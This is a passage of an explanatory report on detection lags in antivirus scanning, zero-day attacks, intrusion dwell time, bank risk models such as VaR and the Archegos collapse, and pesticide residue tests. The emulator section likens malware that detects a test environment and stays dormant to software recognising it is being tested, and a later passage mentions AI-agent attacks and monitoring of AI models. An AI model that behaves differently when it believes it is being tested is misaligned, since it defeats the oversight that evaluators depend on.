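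Commercial scanners worked the same way, with longer and better-chosen patterns. After a customer or researcher sent the antivirus company an infected file, an analyst looked for a signature, a sequence of bytes that occurred in every copy of the virus but not in ordinary software. The company checked the signature against a collection of clean files, because a poor signature could make the scanner flag a popular word processor. It then sent the signature to customers, whose scanners searched for it in the files on their disks.

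The method depends on the first step, capturing a file to serve as the reference standard, as the syringe residue did for THG. More staff or faster updates can shorten the later steps, but they don't help detect a virus that nobody has captured.

Detection fell behind again from about 1990, when virus writers began producing viruses that changed with every infection. Cohen had sketched one in 1984 that inserted random, harmless instructions between its working ones. The more effective versions encrypted most of the virus with a different key in each copy and also varied the short routine that decrypted it. Two copies of the same virus might then share no useful sequence of bytes, so a signature from one would not match the other.

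Antivirus companies responded with emulators, software imitations of a computer in which the scanner can run a suspect program without letting it touch the real machine. An encrypted virus has to decrypt itself before it can do anything, so the scanner lets it run for a while inside the emulator and then searches the emulator's memory for the signature of the decrypted virus. The company still needs a sample to find this signature, but one signature again covers many copies.

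Emulation is slow, so a scanner can run each program only briefly, and a virus that waits longer to act will not reveal itself. An emulator also never imitates a real computer perfectly, and a program that detects the difference can stay inactive until it reaches a real machine. This makes malware an early case of software recognizing that it is being tested.

### Behaviour monitoring and shared records

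A behaviour monitor watches programs while they run on the real computer and raises an alarm at actions that are common in malware but rare otherwise, such as a newly installed program starting to encrypt thousands of documents. It can catch malware that no analyst has seen before, because its designers need to know only what malware typically does. Companies now sell such monitoring as endpoint detection and response (EDR), and AI developers have begun to monitor their models' behaviour in a similar way.

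Cohen had described the basic trade-off in 1984. If an event is rare in normal use, a system can report it whenever its frequency passes a threshold. But an attacker who learns the threshold can stay below it by working more slowly. If the defender lowers the threshold, more legitimate programs set off the alarm, such as backup software, which also reads and copies many files.

Antivirus companies can also combine records from many computers. With data from millions of customers, a company can check how rare an unfamiliar program is, which is impossible from one machine alone. A file that has run on a million machines for a year without trouble is probably harmless, while one that exists on only three machines deserves a closer look. Rarity alone proves little, because every new program is rare at first. There are also so many files that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.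 Symantec, an antivirus company, had records of about 300 million different files by 2012, so a rule that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them would raise 30,000 false alarms.

Shared records have a second use. Like the IOC's frozen urine samples, they make retrospective testing possible.

### Eighteen flaws in old download records

Many attacks exploit a flaw in ordinary software, such as one in a document reader that lets a malicious file take over the computer. A zero-day attack uses such a flaw before it is publicly disclosed, when the software company usually has no fix ready and antivirus companies have no signature for detecting the attack.

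*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) measured how long such attacks last. The data came from Symantec customers who had agreed to share a report of each program they downloaded. Each report contained the time and a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that identifies it. Between February 2008 and March 2012, 11 million computers sent 32 billion reports. The reports covered every program, harmless or not, so they included malware that no scanner recognised when it arrived.

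The researchers worked backwards from what they knew by 2012. They took a public list of disclosed flaws in Windows and Windows software and looked up which known malware exploited each one. They got the hashes of this malware from the many copies that Symantec's scanners had since detected. They then searched the download reports for the earliest appearance of each hash. If a file had appeared before the flaw it exploited was disclosed, they counted a zero-day attack.

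They found 18 such flaws, including 11 for which nobody had previously reported a zero-day attack. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with an average of 312 days and a median of eight months. Files that exploited four of the flaws had been in circulation for 8 to 30 months by the time of disclosure. Public databases listed exploits for these four as becoming available within a day of disclosure, so the public record alone would have suggested almost no lag.

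Most of the attacks reached very few computers. Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, and for eight of them the files appeared on three computers or fewer. Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself), was an exception. It infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months without being detected, even though wide spread makes early capture more likely.

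The averages are probably too low, because the records start in February 2008 and cannot show attacks before then. The start and disclosure dates that Bilge and Dumitras list for each flaw reflect this limit. The overall average calculated from those dates is also somewhat higher than the 312 days given in the paper's text.

| Year of disclosure | Flaws | Average days in use before disclosure |
|---|---:|---:|
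| 2008 | 2 | 159 |
| 2009 | 8 | 227 |
| 2010 | 6 | 506 |
| 2011 | 2 | 657 |
| All | 18 | 360 |

When disclosure came later, the researchers could look further back, and the attacks appear to have lasted longer. Attackers may also have become better at hiding during these years, but the two earliest start dates, 5 and 13 February 2008, fall in the month when the records begin, so those attacks may well have started earlier.

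A more serious bias comes from attacks that never came to light. The search could start only from flaws that someone had disclosed and malware that Symantec had learned to detect, so it left out any flaw that attackers were still using in secret in 2012. Omitting these censored cases also lowers the average. The search even missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's own analysts had already reported. Some attacks on these flaws worked through websites or documents, which the download records did not include, and others used malware with a different hash in every copy.

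The start date for a flaw could instead be too early. Scanners often give all versions of a worm the same name, so an early version may have appeared in the records before its author added the exploit. This is a minor concern for most of the 18 flaws, because the scanner had recognised the exploit itself and not a family of worms, but it matters more for the few large outbreaks.

Stuxnet, a worm that came to light in 2010, is the best-known example in the data. It combined four zero-day flaws to attack industrial control systems. One of them, in the way Windows handled shortcut files, was publicly disclosed on 17 July 2010. The earliest file linked to that flaw dates from 13 February 2008, a lag of 885 days and the longest in the study. The lag applies to the flaw, not to Stuxnet, because other malware had used the same flaw for more than two years. Defenders missed several chances to find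 it. If they had caught the other malware earlier, Stuxnet would have had one fewer zero-day flaw to use.

Disclosure lets antivirus companies write signatures, but it also informs other criminals. After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. The most intense misuse can therefore begin when the detection lag ends and continue until users install the patch.

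### How long undisclosed flaws survive

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined the question from the attackers' side. Lillian Ablon and Bogart obtained data on more than 200 flaws, covering 2002 to 2016. The data came from a private group that searched for flaws and wrote exploits for them. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

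These flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Federal Times reports that 40% were still secret when the study appeared, while Motherboard reports more than half.

The RAND figure is about eight times the 312 days that Bilge and Dumitras found, partly because the studies measured different periods. According to Defense Daily, RAND counted from the first private discovery of a flaw to its public disclosure, while Bilge and Dumitras counted from the first visible attack. A group can know about a flaw for years without using it, so the 6.9 years indicate how long an attack could remain possible, not how long a typical attack lasts. After discovering a flaw, the group RAND studied needed a median of only 22 days to write a working exploit.

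Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the dataset is small and possibly unrepresentative. A skilled group might prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find, which would make the average longer than for flaws in general. Even so, the figure includes flaws that no defender had yet discovered, which the download records could not show.

### How long intruders stay undetected today

A more recent measure is dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in an organisation's systems before someone notices. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes the median every year for the break-ins it investigates. It fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 by 2023, according to the security site Fixed Intel. It then rose to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

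Some kinds of intrusion go undetected for much longer than the overall median, even though all the victims could buy the same products. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained jobs as remote IT workers under false pretences, almost nine times the figure for all cases. Intrusions with one backdoor, a program that gives an attacker hidden access, lasted 393 days on average.

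Better instruments only partly explain the short lag. Criminals who encrypt a company's files for ransom have to announce themselves to get paid, and in 44% of ransomware cases in 2025 the victim first learned of the break-in from the attacker. Detection has also improved, as organisations discovered the intrusion themselves in 52% of all cases, up from 43% in 2024. Mandiant's figures, too, leave out intrusions that nobody has yet discovered, because they cover only those a client asked the company to investigate.

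Spies stay hidden for longer partly because they choose devices that nobody monitors. Routers and other devices at the edge of a network often cannot run EDR software, so a defender may have excellent monitoring on every laptop and none on the device that connects them to the internet. A more sensitive test on the laptops would not close this gap. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) recommends that companies monitor behaviour on edge devices too, because attackers change their tools too quickly for companies to rely on fixed signatures alone.

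Short storage periods make the problem worse. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, so if an intruder is discovered after 393 days, the record of how they got in was deleted about ten months earlier. Anti-doping officials had the same difficulty with CERA.

Zero-day attacks also remain common. Kutscher reports that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws an estimated seven days, on average, before the software company released a patch.

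### Attacks with the help of AI

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes attackers who increasingly delegate their work to software in which AI agents search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Much of this software was originally built for specialists who test an organisation's defences with its permission.

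The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. For now the agents are also easy to detect, because they try so many things that they leave conspicuous traces. Existing instruments therefore covered this new capability from the start, with a detection lag close to zero for most of these attacks.

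The NCSC warned that this could change if developers of such software made stealth a priority. A week later, on 1 December, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the test contained no planted flaw. The November finding described attacks that defenders had seen, many of which used cheap, openly available models, while the December result showed what the most capable models could do under test.

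## Derivatives: pricing formulas, risk models and missing trade data

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of a share or a borrower's ability to repay a loan. Derivatives are legal and both parties keep records of them, so monitors don't have to capture hidden samples as they do with malware. Even so, the instruments for monitoring derivatives arrived at very different times. A formula for pricing options appeared in the same year as the Chicago options exchange. Banks got a common measure of their own trading risk about 20 years later, and American regulators still lacked data on some important contracts in 2021.

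An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price. Suppose a share costs $100 today and an investor pays for the right to buy it for $100 in a year. If the share then costs $130, the option is worth $30. If it costs $90, the investor lets the option lapse and loses only the amount paid for it.

A credit default swap pays out if a borrower defaults. Suppose a bank holds $10 million of an airline's bonds and pays an insurer $200,000 a year for protection. If the airline goes bankrupt and the bonds fall to 40% of face value, the insurer owes the bank $6 million. The buyer does not have to own any bonds, so the swaps on a company can add up to more than its debts.

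### The Black–Scholes formula

Traders in Amsterdam dealt in options in the 17th century. Many Americans still saw options as a tool for gamblers and price manipulators when the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973. The following month, according to a column in Today in the Markets, the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. They had worked independently of the exchange. The method lag for exchange-traded options was therefore about a month.

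Black and Scholes reasoned that someone who sells an option can cancel the risk by holding some of the shares. If the share price rises, the seller owes more on the option but gains on the shares. The right number of shares keeps changing, so the seller has to keep trading, but under certain assumptions the total cost is predictable. The option should cost as much as this hedge. For an option to buy a share that pays no dividend, the price is

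C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

S is today's share price, K the fixed price in the contract, T the time left in years and r the interest rate. The volatility, σ, measures how much the share price typically moves in a year, and N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For the option above, with no interest and a volatility of 20%, d₁ is 0.1 and d₂ is −0.1. The option should cost $7.97, and the seller should start by holding 0.54 of a share. At a volatility of 30% the price rises to $11.92.

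Anyone can look up all the inputs except the volatility. A trader can therefore also use the formula as a measuring instrument by running it backwards. From a market price of $11.92, the trader can infer that other traders expect a volatility of about 30%.

The formula assumes that share prices move without sudden jumps, that volatility stays constant, and that percentage changes follow a normal distribution. It also assumes that the seller can trade at any moment without cost, can borrow at a fixed rate, and never trades enough to move the price. Real markets violate all these assumptions to some degree.

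Dan Galai, a doctoral student in Chicago, was the first academic to check the formula against real prices, using the exchange's first six months of data, according to FH Magazine's *Cboe Global Markets*. The formula later succeeded despite its unrealistic assumptions. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argue that it changed prices rather than uncovering an existing pattern. Traders used it to find options that looked too cheap or too expensive, and their trades pushed prices towards the formula. The market also changed in ways that made the assumptions more accurate.

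Economists had also helped make options respectable, so their theory contributed to the growth of the market it measured. The derivatives market was tiny in 1970. By December 2002, contracts worth $165.6 trillion were outstanding, about $27,000 for every person on earth (MacKenzie 2003, *An Equation and Its Worlds*).

### Value at risk

A bank with thousands of derivatives needs to know how much it could lose on all of them together, which it cannot learn from the price of each contract. In the early 1990s, large banks began to estimate this with value at risk (VaR). A bank's 99% one-day VaR is the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. J.P. Morgan published its own method as RiskMetrics in October 1994, in a fifty-page document with free data on about twenty markets, according to *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001). Regulators from the G7 countries adopted their own requirement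 shortly afterwards, according to MSCI's *RiskGrades Technical Document* (2000), and VaR became a basis for setting how much capital banks must hold against trading losses.

Suppose a bank holds a position worth $100 million whose value has a daily volatility of 1%. If daily changes follow a normal distribution, one day in a hundred brings a loss of more than 2.33 times the volatility. The VaR is therefore

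2.33 × 1% × $100 million = $2.33 million,

and the bank should exceed it on about 2.5 days in a year of 250 trading days. Supervisors can check this by counting the exceptions, which are the days when the loss was greater than the VaR. Few instruments in this report come with such a simple test of their own accuracy.

VaR does not show how large the losses are on those 2.5 days. The table compares the normal distribution with a Student's t distribution (four degrees of freedom) that has the same volatility but fatter tails, so extreme changes are more common. It also includes expected shortfall, a rival measure that averages the losses on the worst days. Regulators who prefer it use the worst 2.5% of days.

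| $100 million position, 1% daily volatility | Normal distribution | Fatter tails |
|---|---:|---:|
| 99% value at risk | $2.33 million | $2.65 million |
| 97.5% expected shortfall | $2.34 million | $2.82 million |
| Average wait for a daily loss above $5 million | 14,000 years | 4 years |

The two VaR figures differ by only 14%, yet a loss above $5 million is practically impossible in one case and routine in the other. Expected shortfall is somewhat more sensitive to the fatter tails, differing by about 21%, but that is still a weak warning. Both measures also depend on the bank having chosen the right distribution.

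### How often banks exceeded their value at risk

The first large test came in the summer of 2007, when the market for American mortgage securities began to collapse. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* lists the exceptions five banks reported for the third quarter. Some banks used a 95% VaR, which losses should exceed more often, so the last column shows how many exceptions a correct model would produce in 63 trading days.

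| Bank | Confidence level | Exceptions | Expected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UBS | 99% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 7 | 0.6 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 10 | 3.2 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 5 | 3.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 | 3.2 |

UBS had had no exceptions since 1998. It then had 29 in 2007 and 50 in 2008, according to its *Registration Document*. Lehman's number of exceptions was almost exactly what a correct model would produce, yet Lehman went bankrupt a year later. *Exceptions to the rule* likewise concludes that exceptions could not predict which banks would get into trouble. Exceptions test whether a bank has measured its daily trading losses correctly, but a bank can also fail because it cannot sell its assets or borrow money.

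A broader study, *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014), used confidential daily data from five large American banks. It found that losses hardly ever exceeded VaR before June 2007, when the banks' VaR was about twice as high as necessary. During the crisis, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days at three banks and on 5% and 10% at the other two, when the correct rate was 1%. These days also clustered, so a bank that had just had one was more likely to have another. The true rates were probably higher, because the banks included fees and interest in their daily trading results, which made losses look smaller.

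Three of the five banks used historical simulation, which does not assume a normal distribution. In this method, a bank applies the market movements of each past day to the positions it holds today, ranks the resulting gains and losses, and takes the loss at the 1% mark. UBS used five years of data, or about 1,250 days, so its VaR was roughly the 13th-worst result. The years before 2007 had been calm, so when the crisis began, the 13th-worst result became extreme only after about a dozen days of extreme movements had entered the data. The American banks used one to five years of history and updated it with an average delay of about a month.

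O'Brien and Szerszen also calculated what VaR the banks would have reported with a GARCH model, which estimates volatility mainly from the most recent days. The model still gave too many exceptions during the crisis, but fewer than the banks' own models, and the exceptions no longer came in clusters. Better mathematics would therefore have shortened the delay. But the GARCH model used only the bank's total daily profit or loss, so it could not show a manager which positions were causing the risk.

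The problem returned in early 2020, when Credit Suisse had seven exceptions in the first weeks of the pandemic. That would normally have raised the bank's capital requirement, but the Swiss regulator suspended the penalty, as finews.asia's *Credit Suisse Wins Breather Over Risk Spike* reports.

### Losses outside the risk reports

Most of the 50 VaR exceptions at UBS in 2008 cannot have come from the mortgage securities that nearly ruined the bank, because UBS had removed its least saleable mortgage positions from the VaR calculation on 1 January that year. Before then, the calculation had included these positions, but they had added almost nothing to the VaR.

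The largest losses came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To make one, a bank pools many mortgage securities and sells claims on the pool in slices. The lowest slice bears the first losses, and the top slice loses money only if the losses are very large. The safety of the top slice depends on whether the securities default together. Suppose a pool contains 100 securities, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top slice is safe unless more than 30 default. If the defaults are independent, the top slice will almost never lose money. If all the securities default together or not at all, it has a 5% chance of losing money. A popular formula that David Li published in 2000 expressed the tendency to default together as a correlation, which banks had to estimate from a period with few defaults.

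The Swiss Federal Banking Commission investigated how UBS had dealt with such slices. Its *Subprime Crisis* (2008) explains that the bank had kept top slices with a face value of about $50 billion because their low interest made them hard to sell. Rating agencies had given them their highest grade, AAA, and UBS modelled them as if they were as safe as other AAA debt. Its risk managers considered them neutral for VaR, so the slices did not appear in the main risk reports. UBS also left out positions that it considered fully hedged, even where the hedge covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. By mid-2008 it had written down $21.7 billion on the top slices and $42.8 billion in total.

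This was a failure of coverage. A more sensitive calculation would not have helped as long as UBS treated its largest risk as zero. The bank also ran stress tests, which estimate losses in an imagined crisis. But its staff had discarded the more severe scenarios as unrealistic, and prices fell much further than in any scenario they had tested.

### Expected shortfall in 2026

After the crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall in the capital rules for trading. It published the new standard in 2016 as part of a reform called the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. Ten years later, the EU, Britain and the United States had still not settled how to apply it.

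The new rules were due to take full effect in the EU in January 2027. In June 2026 the European Commission announced a different regime until the end of 2029, subject to a possible veto (Reuters, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*, 2026). It did not want European banks to face stricter rules than their competitors. The American proposal had no deadline, according to Bautzer and Wilkes's *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026). Devasabai's *BoE's Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models* (2026) reports that officials in Britain were reviewing the American and European plans before completing their own. Wilkes's *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (2026) shows that the Commission was still changing details on 3 December.

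*Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that UBS and the Bank of Montreal already operate under the new rules, but both chose the standardised approach, in which the regulator prescribes the calculation and the bank does not need its own expected shortfall model. Risk managers interviewed for *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) expected the latest reforms to persuade only a few more trading desks to use internal models. Expected shortfall was available before the crisis, so almost all of this delay is deployment lag. The delay continues in these three jurisdictions, 19 years after VaR visibly failed.

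### Whether risk models change the markets they measure

A risk model may change the risk it measures, because banks buy and sell according to its results. Suppose several banks each hold the $100 million position from the example and must keep their VaR below $2.5 million. If the daily volatility doubles to 2%, each bank's VaR rises to $4.66 million, and it has to sell almost half of its position. One bank could do this without much effect, but if all of them sell at once, the price falls, the volatility rises further and they have to sell again. The model is based on the assumption that market movements come from outside the banks, but here the banks' own sales are causing them. The economist Jon Danielsson and his colleagues have developed this argument in several papers since 2002.

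The stock market crash of 1987 is the best-known example of such a spiral. In the 1980s many pension funds bought portfolio insurance, a strategy derived from option theory. The insurer sold stock index futures, contracts on which the seller gains if prices fall further, as share prices fell, and bought them back as prices rose. This imitated an option that limited the fund's losses. But the strategy relied on the assumptions behind Black–Scholes, including that prices would not jump and that the insurer's trades would not move them. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%, and portfolio insurers were among the largest sellers.

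The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues in *An engine, not a camera* (2006) that financial models affect markets as well as describe them. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* describes cases in which using a model makes its assumptions less true, and its main example is the Black–Scholes option-pricing formula. Brisset dates the formula's success in Chicago to 1973–1987. Since the 1987 crash, traders have charged more for protection against large falls than the formula implies.

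How much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash is uncertain, however. Share prices also fell steeply in countries where hardly anyone used it.

The evidence for a similar spiral in 2007 and 2008 is weaker. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the VaR figures of their five banks did rise together during the crisis, as Danielsson's argument predicts, but over months, while market conditions changed from day to day. They doubt that such a slow increase could have forced banks into sudden joint sales. If they are right, the delay that made VaR a poor warning also limited its side effects. A quicker model, such as GARCH, would have warned the banks earlier but might have made them all sell at the same time.

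Defenders of the models reply that the failure lay mainly in how banks used them and what banks rewarded. The UBS case supports much of this. The SFBC found that managers had set ambitious growth targets and provided cheap internal funding to every business, whatever its risk. The top slices were also attractive to hold because, given their rating, the rules required little capital against them. A measure can lose its value once it becomes a target, as has also happened with AI benchmarks. UBS later blamed its pay systems, among other things, in a statement quoted in *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008*.

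Yet the SFBC found no evidence that anyone at UBS had knowingly taken incalculable risks to get a bonus. The people who built up the positions believed that the bank's risk controls worked. The low risk figures were one reason managers felt safe, so it is hard to separate the models from their use. The GARCH comparison shows that the mathematics was also partly to blame for the exceptions. Misuse is a stronger explanation for the largest losses at UBS, because the bank had excluded the risk by assumption before it calculated anything.

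### The missing record of credit default swaps

Even if every bank had measured its own risk correctly, nobody could have added up the risks across the market without a record of who had traded with whom. This mattered most for credit default swaps, because a bank that buys one is protected only if the seller can pay.

Banks had traded these swaps since the 1990s, often by telephone and with paper confirmations that arrived much later. The Depository Trust and Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which processes trades for the financial industry, offered an electronic service that matched the two sides' records. Its share of credit derivative trades rose from 15% in 2004 to more than 80% in 2006, according to DerivSource. In November 2006 DTCC opened a central register, the Trade Information Warehouse. At first it contained only new trades, but DeMaria and Collazo write in *Trade Information Warehouse*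 that dealers soon began to add older ones. If the register counts as the instrument, the detection lag was roughly a decade.

After Lehman's bankruptcy in September 2008, commentators complained that credit default swaps had no central registry. DTCC called this "grossly misleading" in a statement carried by DerivSource and said that traders had recorded the vast majority of swaps in its register since 2006. The register proved useful when rumours spread that the payments due on Lehman swaps could reach $400 billion. DTCC countered them by publishing its data, according to A-Team Insight. Most dealers had both bought and sold protection on Lehman, so their debts largely cancelled out and the net payments came to about $5.2 billion.

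The register did not prevent the near-collapse of AIG, an American insurance group, in the same week. AIG had sold a great deal of protection on mortgage CDOs. When the CDOs lost value and AIG's own credit rating fell, its customers demanded more collateral than it could provide. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. Each customer knew about its own contracts with AIG, but regulators had recognised how large the total was too late to limit it.

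DTCC and its critics were both partly right, as were the two sides on the CERA test. A register existed, but it belonged to a private company, and no public authority routinely used it to look for dangerous concentrations. It was also best suited to standard contracts, while AIG's were tailor-made. In 2010, when the register covered virtually all credit derivatives, DTCC reported contracts with a face value of $29.6 trillion. About a sixth of that value was in contracts that the parties could confirm only on paper.

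Congress made reporting compulsory with the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 but divided the work between two regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) was given most swaps, and its reporting system started in 2012, as Clarus' *Archegos, Trade Repositories and Initial Margin* explains. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was given swaps on individual shares and credit default swaps on individual companies. The SEC took until 2019 to complete its rules, according to Bloomberg's *Archegos Exposes SEC Blind Spots, Dithering on Market Oversight*, and gave the industry until November 2021 to comply, 13 years after Lehman's bankruptcy.

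### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management, an American firm that managed one investor's fortune, collapsed about seven months before that deadline. Its assets had grown from $500 million in 2013 to almost $10 billion at the end of 2020. It made most of its investments through total return swaps, in which a bank buys shares and passes the gains and losses on to its client. The client puts down only a fraction of the price as security, so with 20% down it can control shares worth five times its money. ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), an analysis by the EU's securities regulator, notes that Credit Suisse let the average security it held from Archegos fall to 7.5% in 2019, which allows a client to control shares worth more than 13 times its money.

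Archegos made similar bets with several banks, and none of them knew how much it had borrowed from the others. In March 2021 the shares it had bet on most heavily began to fall, the banks asked for more money, and on 26 March it could not pay. The banks then sold the shares they had bought for it, which pushed prices down further. Together the banks lost more than $10 billion, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse and $2.9 billion at Nomura.

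American regulators had little chance of noticing the danger. Investors had to disclose a holding of more than 5% of a company's shares, but swaps did not count towards that threshold. According to the SEC's later complaint, Archegos held more than half the shares in five companies, counting its swaps. The rules also exempted firms that manage a single family's money from the reports hedge funds must file.

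In Europe, by contrast, banks had to report every swap. ESMA later found from these reports that the face value of Archegos's swaps with EU banks had grown by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March 2021. By late February, five shares made up 80% of Archegos's bets on rising prices. The data could have served as a warning two months before the collapse. But ESMA published this analysis in May 2022, 14 months after the collapse, and nothing suggests that anyone had drawn the same conclusion from the reports in time. This retrospective test showed that routine monitoring requires more than collecting records.

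The European data were also incomplete. Archegos did most of its reported business with British banks, which stopped reporting to the EU system at the end of 2020 because of Brexit. Its total recorded exposure therefore dropped just before the most dangerous increase began. *Could global regulators miss another Archegos whale?* concludes that finding such positions requires access to data across borders.

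The American rules took effect on 8 November 2021, so the legal gap that hid Archegos's swaps from regulators had closed by 2026. But *Archegos shows up US swaps reporting shambles* argued that problems with the existing swap data would also limit the new reports. *Archegos, LME show swaps data blindspots* reports that in May 2022 the CFTC's chairman, Rostin Behnam, suggested that gaps in his agency's rules might have let risks build up unseen.

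A bank also cannot learn from reports to a regulator what its client owes to other banks. ESMA notes that the banks could have demanded extra collateral for such concentrated bets, but that this might not have been enough unless they knew about the client's similar positions elsewhere. In December 2021 the SEC proposed that investors publicly disclose large swap positions, which would let banks add up a client's positions themselves.

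## Pesticide residues: from arsenic to DDT and glyphosate

The pesticides farmers use to kill insects, weeds and fungi can leave traces, called residues, on food. Residues should be easier to monitor than doping or malware, since they cannot adapt to a test and manufacturers can supply pure samples of the pesticides. But the US government did not regularly test food for glyphosate, the country's most widely used pesticide, until more than 40 years after it went on sale.

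### Arsenic on fruit

In 1836 the British chemist James Marsh published a test for arsenic, then a common murder poison. An analyst adds zinc and acid to the sample, which turn any arsenic into a gas. When the gas passes through a heated glass tube, it leaves a dark, shiny film of arsenic on the glass. The test could detect about a fiftieth of a milligram.

American farmers began dusting potatoes with an arsenic compound in the late 1860s. Another compound, lead arsenate, came into use in the 1890s and became a standard fruit spray. Marsh's test for arsenic predated the first compound by about 30 years and the second by more than 50, so the method lag was negative. But the US government set a limit for arsenic on apples and pears only in the late 1920s, after British officials had objected to American fruit. By 1932 the limit was about 1.4 milligrams of arsenic trioxide per kilogram. A kilogram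 of apples at that limit contained roughly 50 times as much arsenic as Marsh's test needed to detect it.

Monitoring of lead arsenate lagged by about 35 years, if the lag ended when routine checks of fruit began. All of this was deployment lag, because chemists had a sensitive enough test the whole time but inspectors had no residue limit to enforce.

### Early tests for DDT

The insecticide DDT went on general sale in the United States in 1945, after armies used it against lice and mosquitoes in the Second World War. It breaks down slowly and builds up in fat, so it can pass from sprayed fodder into milk. Chemists measure such residues in parts per million (ppm), where 1 ppm is one milligram per kilogram of food.

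One early test for insecticide residues used live flies. A chemist extracted the residue from a crop, dried the extract, exposed flies to it for a set time and compared the number of survivors with results from known amounts of DDT. Any insecticide could kill the flies, so the test could not identify which one was present. At a hearing on DDT in Wisconsin in the late 1960s, a chemist testified that his laboratory had calculated the result as DDT or as dieldrin, another insecticide, depending on which the customer asked about. Fats and waxes left in the extract could also disable the flies' wings, which led staff to count living flies as dead. Laboratories were still using flies to screen canned food quickly at the time of the hearing.

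The Schechter–Haller test, which American government chemists published in 1945, reacted to DDT itself. Chemists treated an extract with nitric and sulphuric acid, then added sodium methylate. If DDT was present, the mixture turned blue, and an instrument measured the depth of the colour. The test could ordinarily detect DDT down to about 0.1 ppm. It was available as soon as farmers could buy DDT, so the method lag was close to zero. But it could not detect the other insecticides that companies introduced over the following years.

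In 1959 Paul Mills, a chemist at the US Food and Drug Administration, published a method that could find several pesticides at once. A column of absorbent powder first removes fats and other constituents from the food extract. An analyst then puts a drop of the cleaned extract on a sheet of filter paper and stands the paper in solvent. As the solvent climbs, it carries each pesticide a different distance. A spray containing silver nitrate then makes the spots visible.

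Mills's method was no more sensitive than the colour test. According to the chemist at the Wisconsin hearing, it could detect 0.1 ppm in crops but only about 1 ppm in milk and butter. Laboratories adopted it because it covered more pesticides, and they often did not know what a farmer had sprayed.

### The electron capture detector

Gas chromatography brought greater sensitivity. The laboratory heats the extract until it vaporises, and an inert gas carries it through a long, narrow column coated or packed with a liquid. Each chemical spends a different share of its time dissolved in the liquid, so they leave the column one after another. A detector at the end records each one as a peak. As FDA's *Pesticide Analytical Manual* (1996) explains, the time a chemical takes to pass through the column identifies it, and the strength of the signal gives the amount. The laboratory compares both with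 a reference standard. The technique works only for chemicals that vaporise without breaking down.

The British scientist James Lovelock developed the electron capture detector in the late 1950s. It contains a weak radioactive source that knocks electrons out of the passing gas. An electrode collects these electrons, which produces a small, steady current. Chlorine-rich molecules such as DDT capture electrons very readily and become heavy, slow-moving ions. Positive ions neutralize most of these before they reach the electrode. The current therefore falls, and the size of the fall shows how much of the chemical is present. Most food constituents capture hardly any electrons, so the detector can pick up even a tiny amount of DDT.

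*Pesticide Residues* (Cook and Williams, 1965), a review by two FDA chemists, reported that the new detector could find some chlorinated pesticides at 0.01 to 0.001 ppm, concentrations 10 to 100 times lower than the colour test could detect. The lower figure is equivalent to one gram in 1,000 tonnes of food.

| Method | What it could detect | Smallest usual residue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---:|---|
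| Fly test | Anything that kills flies | Not very sensitive | Could not identify the insecticide |
| Colour test (1945) | DDT | 0.1 ppm | Missed other pesticides |
| Paper chromatography (1959) | Several chlorinated pesticides | 0.1 ppm in crops, 1 ppm in milk | No gain in sensitivity |
| Gas chromatography with electron capture (about 1960) | Many chlorinated pesticides | 0.001–0.01 ppm | Reacted to contaminants |

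The detector reacted to contaminants, which was a serious problem. The FDA's manual lists false signals from impure solvents, plastic containers, air filters and the rubber seals of kitchen-style blenders. Lovelock himself warned that a complex mixture could produce completely false results. Two pesticides could also take the same time to pass through a column, so careful laboratories ran the extract again through a second column with a different liquid.

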